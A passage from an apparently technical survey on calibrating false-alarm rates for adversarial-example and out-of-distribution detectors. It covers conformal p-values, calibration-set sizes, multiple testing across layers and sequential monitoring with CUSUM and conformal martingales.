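The false alarm rate has mean r = ℓ/(n + 1) and standard deviation √(r(1 − r)/(n + 2)). Bates and colleagues credit the result to earlier work on conformal prediction, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives the same proof. The formula doesn't depend on the detector or the type of data, so only more reference images will reduce the spread, not better activations or a cleverer score.

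The table shows what this means at α = 5 percent. The last column gives a stricter cut-off for p, explained below.

| Calibration images | Standard deviation of the true rate | Range covering 90% of calibration sets | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Cut-off for p that keeps the rate below 5% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% | 44% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% | 48% | 3.9% |
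| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | 49% | 4.6% |

Adding calibration images reduces how far the false alarm rate is likely to exceed the 5 percent target, but the chance of exceeding it stays near one half because the distribution of the rate is centred on the target. A defender who needs a rate of roughly 5 percent can use the ordinary p-value with a large calibration set, but one who has promised not to exceed 5 percent needs a stricter cut-off, however many images they have.

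Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested whether false-alarm rates on real images follow the predicted Beta distribution. They divided more than 530,000 SVHN house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had almost exactly the predicted parameters.

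The guarantee also applies only to clean inputs as a whole. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that it does not hold within a sub-population. A detector could flag 5 percent of all clean photographs but 30 percent of those taken at night.

### Low false-alarm rates need many more images

The conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which it reaches when the new input scores higher than all n calibration images. A detector therefore needs at least 999 calibration images to raise an alarm at a 0.1 percent level. With 100, it can never do so, however different the input is from a clean one. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) studies factory inspection systems that start with as few as one to eight normal images of each product. With four images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so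 the lowest usable level is 20 percent.

The false-alarm rate is still unreliable when the calibration set has only the minimum number of images. With 999 images and a 0.1 percent level, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single unusual image can determine it. Across calibration sets, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 999) distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean. About one calibration set in 20 gives a rate above 0.3 percent, three times the target.

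Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate, as a fraction of the target α, is proportional to 1/√(nα), where nα is roughly the number of calibration images that score above the threshold. With 100 calibration images and a 10 percent target, the true rate exceeds 15 percent about one time in 18. With 1,600 images and a 1 percent target, the true rate still has about a 3 percent chance of exceeding 1.5 percent. To keep the standard deviation to a tenth of the target, a defender needs nα to be about 100. That takes about 2,000 images at a 5 percent level, 10,000 at the 1 percent level that Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, and 100,000 at 0.1 percent.

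A small calibration set also makes it hard to tell how suspicious an input is. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) derives the same kind of formula for an individual p-value. If a small fraction u of clean inputs would score higher than the new one, the relative error of p is about 1/√(nu), where n is the size of the calibration set. Suppose only one clean image in 10,000 would score higher than an adversarial image. With 1,000 calibration images, the p-value will be 1/1,001 about nine times out of ten. An image that one clean image in 1,000 would outscore would often get the same p-value.

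### A stricter threshold

To be confident about the calibration set in hand, a defender can lower the cut-off until an unlucky set is improbable. They first choose δ, the acceptable risk that the true rate exceeds α. Then:

1. For each ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute the probability that a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) variable exceeds α.
2. Keep the largest ℓ for which this probability is at most δ.
3. Flag an input if p ≤ ℓ/(n + 1).

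With 1,000 images and α and δ both at 5 percent, this gives ℓ = 39 instead of 50, so the cut-off is 3.9 percent. With 100 images, ℓ is 2 and the cut-off is 2.0 percent. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) finds ℓ by repeatedly halving the search range, and *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same correction for conformal prediction. Statisticians have used such "tolerance limits" since the 1940s.

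The stricter cut-off lowers the detection rate. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed and an attack raises them by 2.5 standard deviations. With a threshold that gives exactly 5 percent false alarms, the detector would catch 80 percent of the attacks. With the stricter cut-off, it would catch about 79 percent if calibrated on 10,000 images, 77 percent on 1,000 and 67 percent on 100. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate, then, the extra assurance lowers detection by only about 3 percentage points or less once there are about 1,000 calibration images.

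*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) tested this correction on photographs of manufactured parts. With 150 calibration images, a 10 percent target and 95 percent confidence, the rule set the threshold at the 142nd lowest score, leaving eight above it. By the Beta result, the average false-alarm rate should be 9/151, or 6.0 percent. The measured averages ranged from 4.8 to 6.8 percent across nine combinations of detector and imaging method.

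On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six runs had a false-alarm rate of 12.3 percent. This rate was measured on 786 normal images and has a 95 percent interval of about 10.2 to 14.8 percent, so measurement error doesn't explain the failure. But the guarantee allows about 3 percent of calibration sets to fail, and if the six runs were independent, there would be about a 17 percent chance of at least one failure. One failure is therefore not evidence against the method, although a factory using that calibration set would still get the extra false alarms.

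### Why 59 clean images is the minimum

The procedure fails if even ℓ = 1 is too risky. With ℓ = 1, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the true false alarm rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, where n is the number of calibration images. For α = 5 percent, this probability is 0.051 with 58 images and 0.049 with 59, so 95 percent confidence requires at least 59 images.

Fifty-nine independent clean images are also enough to test a detector whose threshold is already fixed. If its true false-alarm rate were 5 percent or more, the chance of no alarms in 59 trials would be less than 5 percent, so seeing none certifies a rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Thai and Nguyen prove that no method of this kind can use fewer images unless it assumes something about the distribution. The minimum is 14 images for a 20 percent rate and 29 for 10 percent. Deng calculates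 that a 1 percent rate needs 299, and the same formula gives 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

These minimums are optimistic because they apply only when the detector raises no false alarms. If it raises one, certifying a 5 percent false alarm rate takes 93 images instead of 59. Even a detector with a true rate of 1 percent has about a 45 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 59 images.

The images must also be independent, so copies do not add to the sample size. Thai and Nguyen wanted a threshold that would work for a new category of product, so their independent units were categories, and they had only three or four for the final check. They could not certify a usable threshold in any of their 960 configurations. Treating the 72 to 191 images available for that check as the units gave usable thresholds in 37 to 60 percent of cases, but these applied only to images from the same mixture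 of categories. Similarly, if a defender takes 1,000 frames from ten videos, the sample size for a claim about new videos is closer to ten.

### Three bounds on the false-alarm rate

Unlike the Beta quantile, the Clopper-Pearson bound applies when the threshold is fixed in advance and the defender counts x false alarms among n new clean images. The upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the false-alarm rate at which the probability of x or fewer false alarms is exactly δ. It equals the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution.

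When the threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration score, ℓ − 1 calibration scores lie above it. Putting x = ℓ − 1 into the Clopper-Pearson formula gives Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), the same distribution as before, so the two bounds agree. With 1,000 images and ℓ = 50, both give an upper limit of 6.2 percent on the false alarm rate at 95 percent confidence.

The agreement depends on fixing ℓ before looking at the scores. A defender may prefer to draw the curve of false alarms against threshold and then pick a convenient point. This calls for a bound that holds at every threshold at once, and the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. In the form that Bates and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

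true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) at every threshold.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 5 percent, the added term is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed rate of 5 percent gives a limit of 9.3 percent, compared with 6.2 percent from the Beta quantile. To keep the limit at 5 percent, the defender would need a threshold that only seven of the 1,000 calibration images reach. The detection rate would then fall to about 52 percent in the example above, where the attack raises scores by 2.5 standard deviations. The defender could not certify a rate below 4.3 percent at any threshold.

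DKW does badly here because it adds the same amount at every threshold, although the observed rate is much less uncertain near 0 than near 50 percent. Bates and colleagues propose bounds that also hold at every threshold but are tighter at low rates. With 1,000 calibration images and δ at 10 percent, their bound based on the Simes inequality turns a p-value of 0.025 into 0.038 and the smallest possible value, 0.001, into 0.0046. DKW would turn the smallest value into about 0.04. (Bates and colleagues put this last figure above 0.1, but the formula in their paper gives 0.04.) *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) tightens the correction further and keeps the exact guarantee. If a defender needs only one threshold and can choose α beforehand, the Beta quantile is still the best choice.

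### Thresholds with no correction

Many developers simply pick the threshold at which the error rate on their calibration data is within the limit. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, June 2026), an audit, measured how often this goes wrong. It studied selective classification of signals, not detectors of adversarial examples. In selective classification, a system accepts the inputs it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The audit covered detecting faulty machines by their sound and recognising AI-generated images, and the error rate was the share of accepted inputs that the system got wrong.

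Each synthetic trial in the audit used 200 calibration points to set the threshold and 5,000 new points to measure the error rate. With a 5 percent error budget, the error rate at the uncorrected threshold exceeded the budget in 49, 73 and 70 percent of trials, depending on how common errors were in the data. On real recordings and images, tested with various budgets, it exceeded the budget in up to 68 percent of random splits.

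An uncorrected threshold is set to match the limit exactly, with no margin, so a figure near one half is unsurprising given the Beta result. The higher figures probably come from the search, which tries up to 200 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes. This favours thresholds that passed by chance.

Zhou and Wang corrected for searching over thresholds by dividing δ by the number of candidates before applying each bound. With this correction, the Clopper-Pearson rule never exceeded its error budget in the synthetic trials, but at a 5 percent budget it accepted less than 1 percent of inputs. At that budget, with 200 candidates and δ at 10 percent, the rule needs at least 149 accepted points with no errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, would need 1,520, but only 200 were available. A defender who chooses among several layers or scores on the same calibration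 images faces the same problem, and it is usually more efficient to make that choice on separate data.

### Why training images can't set the threshold

The conformal guarantee requires the detector to score the calibration images and the new input with the same fixed formula. A detector trained on the calibration images tends to give them lower anomaly scores than new clean images. For example, if a detector scores each image by its distance to the nearest training image, every training image scores zero because it is its own nearest neighbour. A threshold set on the training images would therefore be zero, and the detector would flag every new image that was not an exact copy of one of them.

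The effect is less obvious with the Mahalanobis distance, but it can still be large. Suppose a defender fits a mean and covariance matrix to 512 activations from each of 5,000 images, then sets the threshold so that 5 percent of those same images exceed it. If the activations are normally distributed, the average squared distance is 512 for the training images but 571 for new clean images, and more than half of the new images would trigger false alarms. With 50,000 training images, the false-alarm rate would be about 7 percent, which is still above the intended 5 percent.

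In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a detector of machine-written text that also uses the Mahalanobis distance. Their first threshold, a simple quantile, gave about four times the intended number of false alarms. The rate came close to its target after they stabilised the covariance estimate and set the threshold on a separate pool of clean text. Because they made both changes together, the improvement can't be attributed to the separate pool alone. In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025), a simulated physics search selected the most unusual-looking region of the data and computed its p-value on the same data. This gave wrong p-values. Using independent data for the second step corrected them, but left a smaller sample for each step.

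The calibration images for an adversarial-example detector should also be new to the classifier, because a network is usually more confident on images it has trained on, and their activations tend to lie closer to the class averages. A defender with 10,000 unused clean images might use some to choose the layer and fit the detector, and keep the rest for the threshold. Bomatter and colleagues split their calibration set in a similar way, using one part to turn their two statistics into ranks and the other to set the threshold for the combined score. The Beta result applies to the second part. If that part held 2,500 of their 5,000 images, the upper limit on a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be about 5.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, far below the 20 percent limit that they prove.

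A defender with too few images to split can fit the detector several times, leaving out different images each time, and score each image with a version that was not fitted on it. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, include several such methods in their software but warn that these methods have weaker guarantees than the exact one a single split provides. They also list some popular anomaly detectors that do not work with conformal p-values because their scoring formula changes with the data they are scoring.

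### Reference sets for batch tests

Like the conformal p-value, the permutation test for batches guarantees its false alarm rate only on average over both reference sets and queries. Suppose a test with a 5 percent level compares the average of a batch with the average of a reference set of the same size. If the reference average equals the true average, the test will flag only 0.6 percent of clean batches. If the reference average is off by at least two standard errors, as it will be for about one defender in 20, the test will flag 22 percent of clean batches or more until the reference set is replaced.

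A larger reference set fixes this. If it is 20 times the size of the batch, the corresponding rates are 4.5 and 6.6 percent. A defender who tests batches of 50 should therefore have at least 1,000 reference images, even though the permutation test is valid on average with far fewer. Drawing a new random subset from a large clean pool for each test also helps, because an unlucky subset then affects only one test.

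### How certain is a reported rate?

A reported detection rate needs an interval too. If a detector at a fixed threshold catches x of N independent adversarial images, the observed rate is q = x/N, and the Wilson interval for the true rate is

[q + z²/(2N) ± z√(q(1 − q)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 95 detections out of 100, this gives 89 to 98 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, is nearly the same in this case. The textbook formula q ± 1.96√(q(1 − q)/N) is a poor choice for good detectors, because a perfect score gives an interval of zero width.

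Pullu and colleagues ran 15 trials of MMD on raw pixels and got one alarm, which gives a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.2 to 32 percent for the alarm rate. This result is consistent with a test that detects nothing and with one that detects almost a third of the attacks. Zhou and Wang's lowest figure, 49 percent of 100 trials, has a narrower interval of 39 to 59 percent.

These intervals account only for the random choice of test inputs. The threshold also varies by chance, and that variation can matter more. One of Deng's detectors had an average AUROC of 0.974, which varied by only about 0.006 between three random splits of the data, but its detection rate for small defects varied from 45.5 to 87.9 percent. All three splits used the same 33 defect images, so the difference must come from the normal images, which determined both the detector and its threshold.

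The best remedy is to repeat the whole procedure with different calibration sets and report how much the results vary. Zhou and Wang also recommend counting how often the error rate exceeds its limit and giving a binomial interval for that count. *PAC-Wrap* (2022), a method for bounding the error rates of anomaly detectors, reports its results this way. But if the repetitions reuse the same few hundred images, they are not independent, and the interval will be too narrow.

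Some papers avoid the calibration problem by setting the threshold on the test data. Reehorst and Schniter prove a guarantee for thresholds set on a separate validation set, but their experiments report detection rates at the threshold that gives exactly the target false-alarm rate on the test images. This makes little difference at a 5 percent level with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, but with only 100 images, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3 or 8 percent when the reported rate is 5 percent. The reported detection rate would then be too low or too high, respectively.

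## What happens to false alarms when many tests are run?

A false-alarm rate normally describes a single test. But a detector may test a dozen layers for each image, thousands of images a day, or the same stream of traffic every minute, and every extra test is another chance for a false alarm.

### Several layers, one image

Suppose a defender computes a conformal p-value for an image at each of 13 layers and flags the image if any p-value is 0.05 or less. If the tests are independent, a clean image passes all 13 with probability 0.95¹³ = 0.51, so the false-alarm rate is 49 percent. An image's scores at different layers tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the false-alarm rate, but it would be 5 percent only if all 13 tests always agreed.

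The Bonferroni correction tests each of K layers at α/K, which is 0.38 percent for 13 layers when α is 5 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the layers' separate false-alarm rates, so the overall rate is at most α, however the layers depend on one another. The drawback is that at least one layer has to look very unusual to raise an alarm, so six layers that all look only fairly unusual will not raise one.

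The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does give credit for this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍K₎.
2. Find the largest i for which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/K.
3. Reject the null hypotheses that belong to the i smallest p-values. If no i qualifies, reject none.

The procedure is meant to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong (counted as zero when there are no rejections). For a clean image, every rejection is wrong, so the share is 1 whenever the procedure rejects anything, and the false discovery rate equals the probability of a false alarm.

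Suppose a detector tests five layers at an α of 5 percent and gets p-values of 0.012, 0.018, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.01, and every p-value is above it, so the detector raises no alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one below its cut-off, so this procedure rejects the first three null hypotheses and flags the image.

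This version assumes that the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain favourable ways. To allow for any dependence, the defender divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For five layers the divisor is 2.28, and the image in the example then passes. For 13 layers it is 3.18, which makes the first three cut-offs stricter than Bonferroni's, so the procedure is better than Bonferroni's only when at least four layers look unusual.

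Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) used this approach to combine layer scores in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and they explain why adding the scores is risky. Suppose an image has two independent, normally distributed scores, and an unusual input raises one by three standard deviations and lowers the other by three. The sum doesn't change, so a 5 percent test on it detects only 5 percent of such inputs, while Benjamini-Hochberg detects 85 percent. But if both scores rise by 1.5 standard deviations, the sum detects 68 percent and Benjamini-Hochberg detects 56 percent.

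Their procedure flags an image if, for any i,

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/(C·K), with C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The factor 1 + ε, where ε is a safety margin and not the perturbation budget, allows for an unlucky calibration set. Magesh and colleagues prove that, if the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of that set. The size requirement comes from the Beta distribution of the true false-alarm rate. Let aᵢ be (n + 1) times the i-th cut-off, rounded down. For every i, a Beta(aᵢ, n + 1 − aᵢ) variable must be below 1 + ε times its mean with probability at least 1 − δ/K².

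For 11 scores, with α and δ both at 10 percent, about 10,600 calibration images are enough when ε = 1. About 4,000 are enough when ε = 3, but all the cut-offs are then half as high, which makes detection harder.

Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images and up to 11 scores in their experiments. The scores included Mahalanobis scores from several layers, Gram scores (which check whether activations within a layer vary together as they did in training) and one energy score computed from the class scores. The table shows the range of detection rates across four OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 classifiers at a 10 percent false-alarm rate.

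| Method | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, second-to-last layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92–96% | 80–90% |
| Energy | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| All scores, at least half over their thresholds | 81–91% | 81–84% |
| All scores, Bonferroni | 96–97% | 91–97% |
| All scores, Benjamini-Hochberg | 97–98% | 95–98% |

Most of the benefit comes from combining different scores. The choice between Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg usually makes a difference of only one or two percentage points. None of the inputs were adversarial, so the results are not direct evidence about attacks. The calibration images came from CIFAR-10's training set, which the pre-trained classifiers had probably seen. In a separate check, though, the measured false-alarm rates stayed within the theoretical limit.

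### Many images, one calibration set

P-values computed from the same calibration set are not independent. If the set happens to contain too few high-scoring clean images, every new image gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between the p-values of any two clean images is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration images. With 1,000 calibration images, the correlation is about 0.001.

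It isn't harmless when a test adds up many p-values. Fisher's combination test, which a defender might use to turn single-image scores into a batch test, rejects the null hypothesis for m queries if

−2 Σ log pᵢ ≥ the 1 − α quantile of a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom.

For independent p-values, the sum has a mean of 2m and a variance of 4m. The shared calibration set leaves the mean almost unchanged but multiplies the variance by about 1 + γ, where γ = m/n is the number of queries per calibration image. Each pair of queries adds very little, but the number of pairs grows with the square of m. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples the real false-alarm rate approaches

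1 − Φ(z/√(1 + γ)),

where z is 1.645 for a nominal 5 percent test. With a tenth as many queries as calibration images, this gives 5.8 percent. With equal numbers it is 12.2 percent, and with three times as many queries it is 20.5 percent. As γ grows further, the rate approaches 50 percent.

These figures are averages over calibration sets. At γ = 3, the tenth of defenders with the worst calibration sets would have a false-alarm rate of at least 71.7 percent, and collecting more queries would raise it further.

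Bates and colleagues correct the test by adding 2m(√(1 + γ) − 1) to Fisher's sum and dividing the result by √(1 + γ), which restores both the mean and the variance. Dividing alone would also shrink the mean, so the test would miss too many shifts. A permutation test on the pooled scores also avoids the problem, because it reshuffles calibration images and queries together.

A defender who wants to know which images to flag, rather than whether the batch is clean, can use Benjamini-Hochberg without correcting for the shared calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that it keeps the average false discovery rate at or below α times the fraction of queries that are clean. The clean p-values are positively dependent, so when one is small the others tend to be small too, but this kind of dependence does not invalidate the bound.

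For any score threshold, m times the share of calibration images above it estimates how many clean queries are above it. With conformal p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg picks the most permissive threshold at which this estimate is at most α times the number of flagged queries. The estimate can be too low or too high depending on the calibration set, but the procedure still controls the average share of false alarms among flagged queries.

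The procedure also needs a lot of calibration data when attacks are rare. To flag just one image among 10,000 queries with α at 10 percent, it requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less, which is possible only with at least 99,999 calibration images. With only 1,000 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure flags either no queries or at least 100.

Attacks often arrive together, and a defender can use this pattern to decide which queries to flag. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, give the example of cyberattacks concentrated in certain working hours. Their method pairs each query with a separate clean image, computes a p-value for both, and divides both by the same weight, which is larger in suspicious periods. If the query is clean, it and its partner are equally likely to look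 more unusual than the other. So if, at some threshold, 40 queries look more unusual than their partners and 3 partners look more unusual than their queries, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/40, or 10 percent. The method needs an extra clean image for every query.

### When almost every input is clean

Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector has a 99 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 percent, are real.

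Better detection would hardly help, because catching all 100 attacks would still leave 99 percent of alarms false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. By the rule of thumb for calibration sets, estimating a threshold that low to within a tenth takes about a million clean images. A second detector that checks only the flagged inputs could make about half of the alarms real with fewer clean images. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the same unusual photographs will probably trigger false alarms in both detectors.

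Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't remove this problem either, because the guarantee is an average over batches. If the same million inputs are split into 10,000 batches of 100, about 100 batches contain an attack and about 9,900 are clean. If Benjamini-Hochberg at 10 percent reaches its limit on the clean batches, it raises an alarm in about 990 of them. Even if it catches every attack, more than nine in ten of the batches with an alarm are then clean. The false discovery rate is still within its limit because the roughly 8,910 clean batches without an alarm each count as zero in the average.

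### A test every minute

A batch test at the 5 percent level, run once a minute on clean traffic, raises 0.05 × 1,440 = 72 false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one in the first hour. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps repeating it.

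A Bonferroni correction could limit the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5 percent. Each test would then need a p-value of 1/28,800 or less to raise an alarm, which requires at least 28,799 shuffles every minute. The correction would cover only that day.

Many monitors produce even more false alarms because they test a sliding window, such as the latest 50 queries, after every new query. Each test still has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but the monitor runs 50 times as many tests as it would with separate batches of 50. Consecutive windows also share 49 of their 50 queries, so a few odd clean images can set off a long run of alarms before they leave the window.

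*Who Drifted* (2026) studied pipelines in which one AI model grades another's output. It found that a sliding-window test, run at the 5 percent level at every observation, raised a false alarm on 75 percent of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another. On streams that did change, some of the test's apparent detections (16 of 60 and 10 of 60) came before the change.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

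CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an old method from quality control. Instead of treating each batch as a fresh test, it keeps a running total of the evidence. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, combine it with MMD to monitor a model that predicts the movements of nearby vehicles. They split the model's errors into separate blocks of 50, compute the MMD Dₖ between each block and a reference distribution, and update

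Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ),

raising an alarm when Wₖ exceeds a threshold b. The offset ζ should be larger than the usual value of Dₖ on clean data, so that W keeps falling back to zero, but smaller than its value after a change.

Suppose Dₖ averages 0.05 on clean data and 0.20 under attack, with ζ = 0.08 and b = 0.5. One unusual clean block with a value of 0.30 raises W by 0.22, and the following blocks each lower it by about 0.03. Under a sustained attack, W grows by about 0.12 per block and crosses the threshold b at the fifth block, after 250 observations.

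The usual measure of false alarms for such a monitor is the mean time to false alarm, the average wait until the first alarm on clean data. For an independent 5 percent test every minute, this is 20 minutes. For their method, Guo and Su give a lower bound on this time that grows exponentially with the threshold b, while their bound on the detection delay grows only in proportion to b. A higher threshold is therefore worth the added delay. A long mean time can still be misleading. If false alarms come at a constant rate and the mean is 30 days, the chance of one within the first 30 days is 63 percent.

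On three driving datasets, their method reduced the detection delay by 15 to 35 percent compared with earlier methods at a similar mean time to false alarm. They set ζ to the average MMD on normal blocks, which only cancels the upward drift in W, although they say it makes W drift downwards. A defender who copies the method should therefore choose a somewhat larger value.

### Betting against clean data

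Conformal test martingales limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average wait before one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Vovk and colleagues (2003) with the idea of testing exchangeability this way as data arrive.

The method works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by f(p) after each new p-value, where f is a non-negative function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. On clean data, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, so every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. The capital is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Ville's inequality gives the guarantee:

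P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A monitor that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every query for years. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers this limit to 1 percent.

One simple choice is f(p) = 0.5/√p, which increases the capital when p is small. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three queries with p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09 multiply the capital by 2.5, 5 and 1.67. The capital is then 20.8, which is enough for an alarm at the 5 percent level.

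The capital is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Like a small p-value, a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, but a defender can keep multiplying the e-value by the payoffs of new bets and stop at any time without losing the guarantee on false alarms.

The drawback is that the capital shrinks while the data are clean, typically by about 18 percent per query with the function above. If every attacked query has a p-value of 0.05, an attack that starts immediately triggers an alarm after 4 queries. An attack that starts after 1,000 clean queries triggers one only after about 244 attacked queries, because the capital first has to recover.

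A monitor can avoid this by dividing its initial capital among bets that start at different times. If a bet with a thousandth of the capital starts just as the attack begins, it needs only 13 attacked queries to reach 20. The software by Hennhöfer and colleagues includes a mixture of restarts that keeps the guarantee. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) also describes versions based on CUSUM, which limit how often false alarms happen instead of the chance that one ever happens.

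### What the guarantee requires

Vovk's construction ranks each new observation among all the observations so far, so the reference set grows with the stream. The resulting p-values are independent when the data are exchangeable. Because the reference set comes from the stream itself, the test detects changes within the stream. If every query were adversarial from the start, there would be no change to find, so a defender should feed in the clean reference images first. Adversarial queries also join the reference set, so if an attack goes on for long enough, new ones start to look normal.

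Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this, but then the p-values depend on one another, as they do in Fisher's test, so Ville's inequality no longer applies automatically. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses a fixed reference set, and the paper describes the resulting false-alarm limit as nominal, checked only by experiment over the periods tested.

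Overlapping data can break a test's guarantee on false alarms. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead and receive a new score at every step, so consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 outcomes. They simulated streams in which nothing changed and ran a conformal martingale with a 5 percent limit on false alarms. It raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each score used fresh data, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the scores overlapped. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee.

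The same thing seems to happen with real data. On recordings such as electricity use and traffic, the martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs, while the guarantee would allow about 9 if it applied. Keeping only every 96th score cut the share of alarms from 63–67 percent to 3–4 percent, counting each possible starting point separately. Han and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive because the starting points within a run share the same stream. An image monitor that bets on sliding windows would have the same problem, and the obvious remedy is to use separate batches.

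When the stream comes in sessions that end, a defender can instead calibrate on whole sessions. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, to stop runs that are going to fail. Its statistic is the probability of the scores so far in a failed run, divided by their probability in a successful one. If these probabilities were known exactly, the ratio would be a martingale on successful runs and 1/α would be a valid threshold. Because the method has to estimate them, it records the highest value the statistic reaches in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from these maxima, with a margin for an unlucky calibration set.

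On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps to answer, with a false-alarm limit of 40 percent, the results were:

| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, uncorrected threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold from session maxima | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from session maxima | 31% | 78% |

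A limit of 40 percent is far too loose for a detector of attacks, but the method also works with stricter limits. The number of calibration runs needed follows the same formula as for single images, so a 5 percent limit with 95 percent confidence requires at least 59 runs. Each run, however, has to be a complete clean session instead of a single image. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred runs gave good results.

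## When do harmless inputs set off the alarm?

Every false-alarm guarantee so far assumes that clean queries are exchangeable with the reference images. A larger reference set reduces the sampling error in the threshold, but it doesn't help when the distribution of clean queries has changed.

Larger batches make these false alarms more common, because with enough data a good test will detect any real difference, including a harmless one. Suppose a new camera raises the average score of clean images by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a defender with a very large reference set tests the average score of each batch at the 5 percent level. The test will flag 17 percent of clean batches of 50 images, 72 percent of batches of 500 and 94 percent of batches of 1,000.

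### New photographs of the same ten classes

CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, is an example of a mild benign shift. Zhou and colleagues used it to test USAD's two statistics: VD, which measures the spread of the activations, and PCD, which measures their response to random noise. They drew 30 reference sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images and tested 100 batches of 50 queries against each, using a ResNet-18 classifier.

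| Statistic | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged at the ordinary threshold | PGD batches detected, benign alarms limited to 1% | PGD batches detected, benign alarms limited to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 7.77% | 99.57% | 99.93% |
| VD | 9.75% | 99.93% | 100% |

If the ordinary threshold was set at the 5 percent level, as in the other experiments, VD raised almost twice as many false alarms as intended. At that rate, a service that tests one batch a minute would get about 140 false alarms a day instead of 72.

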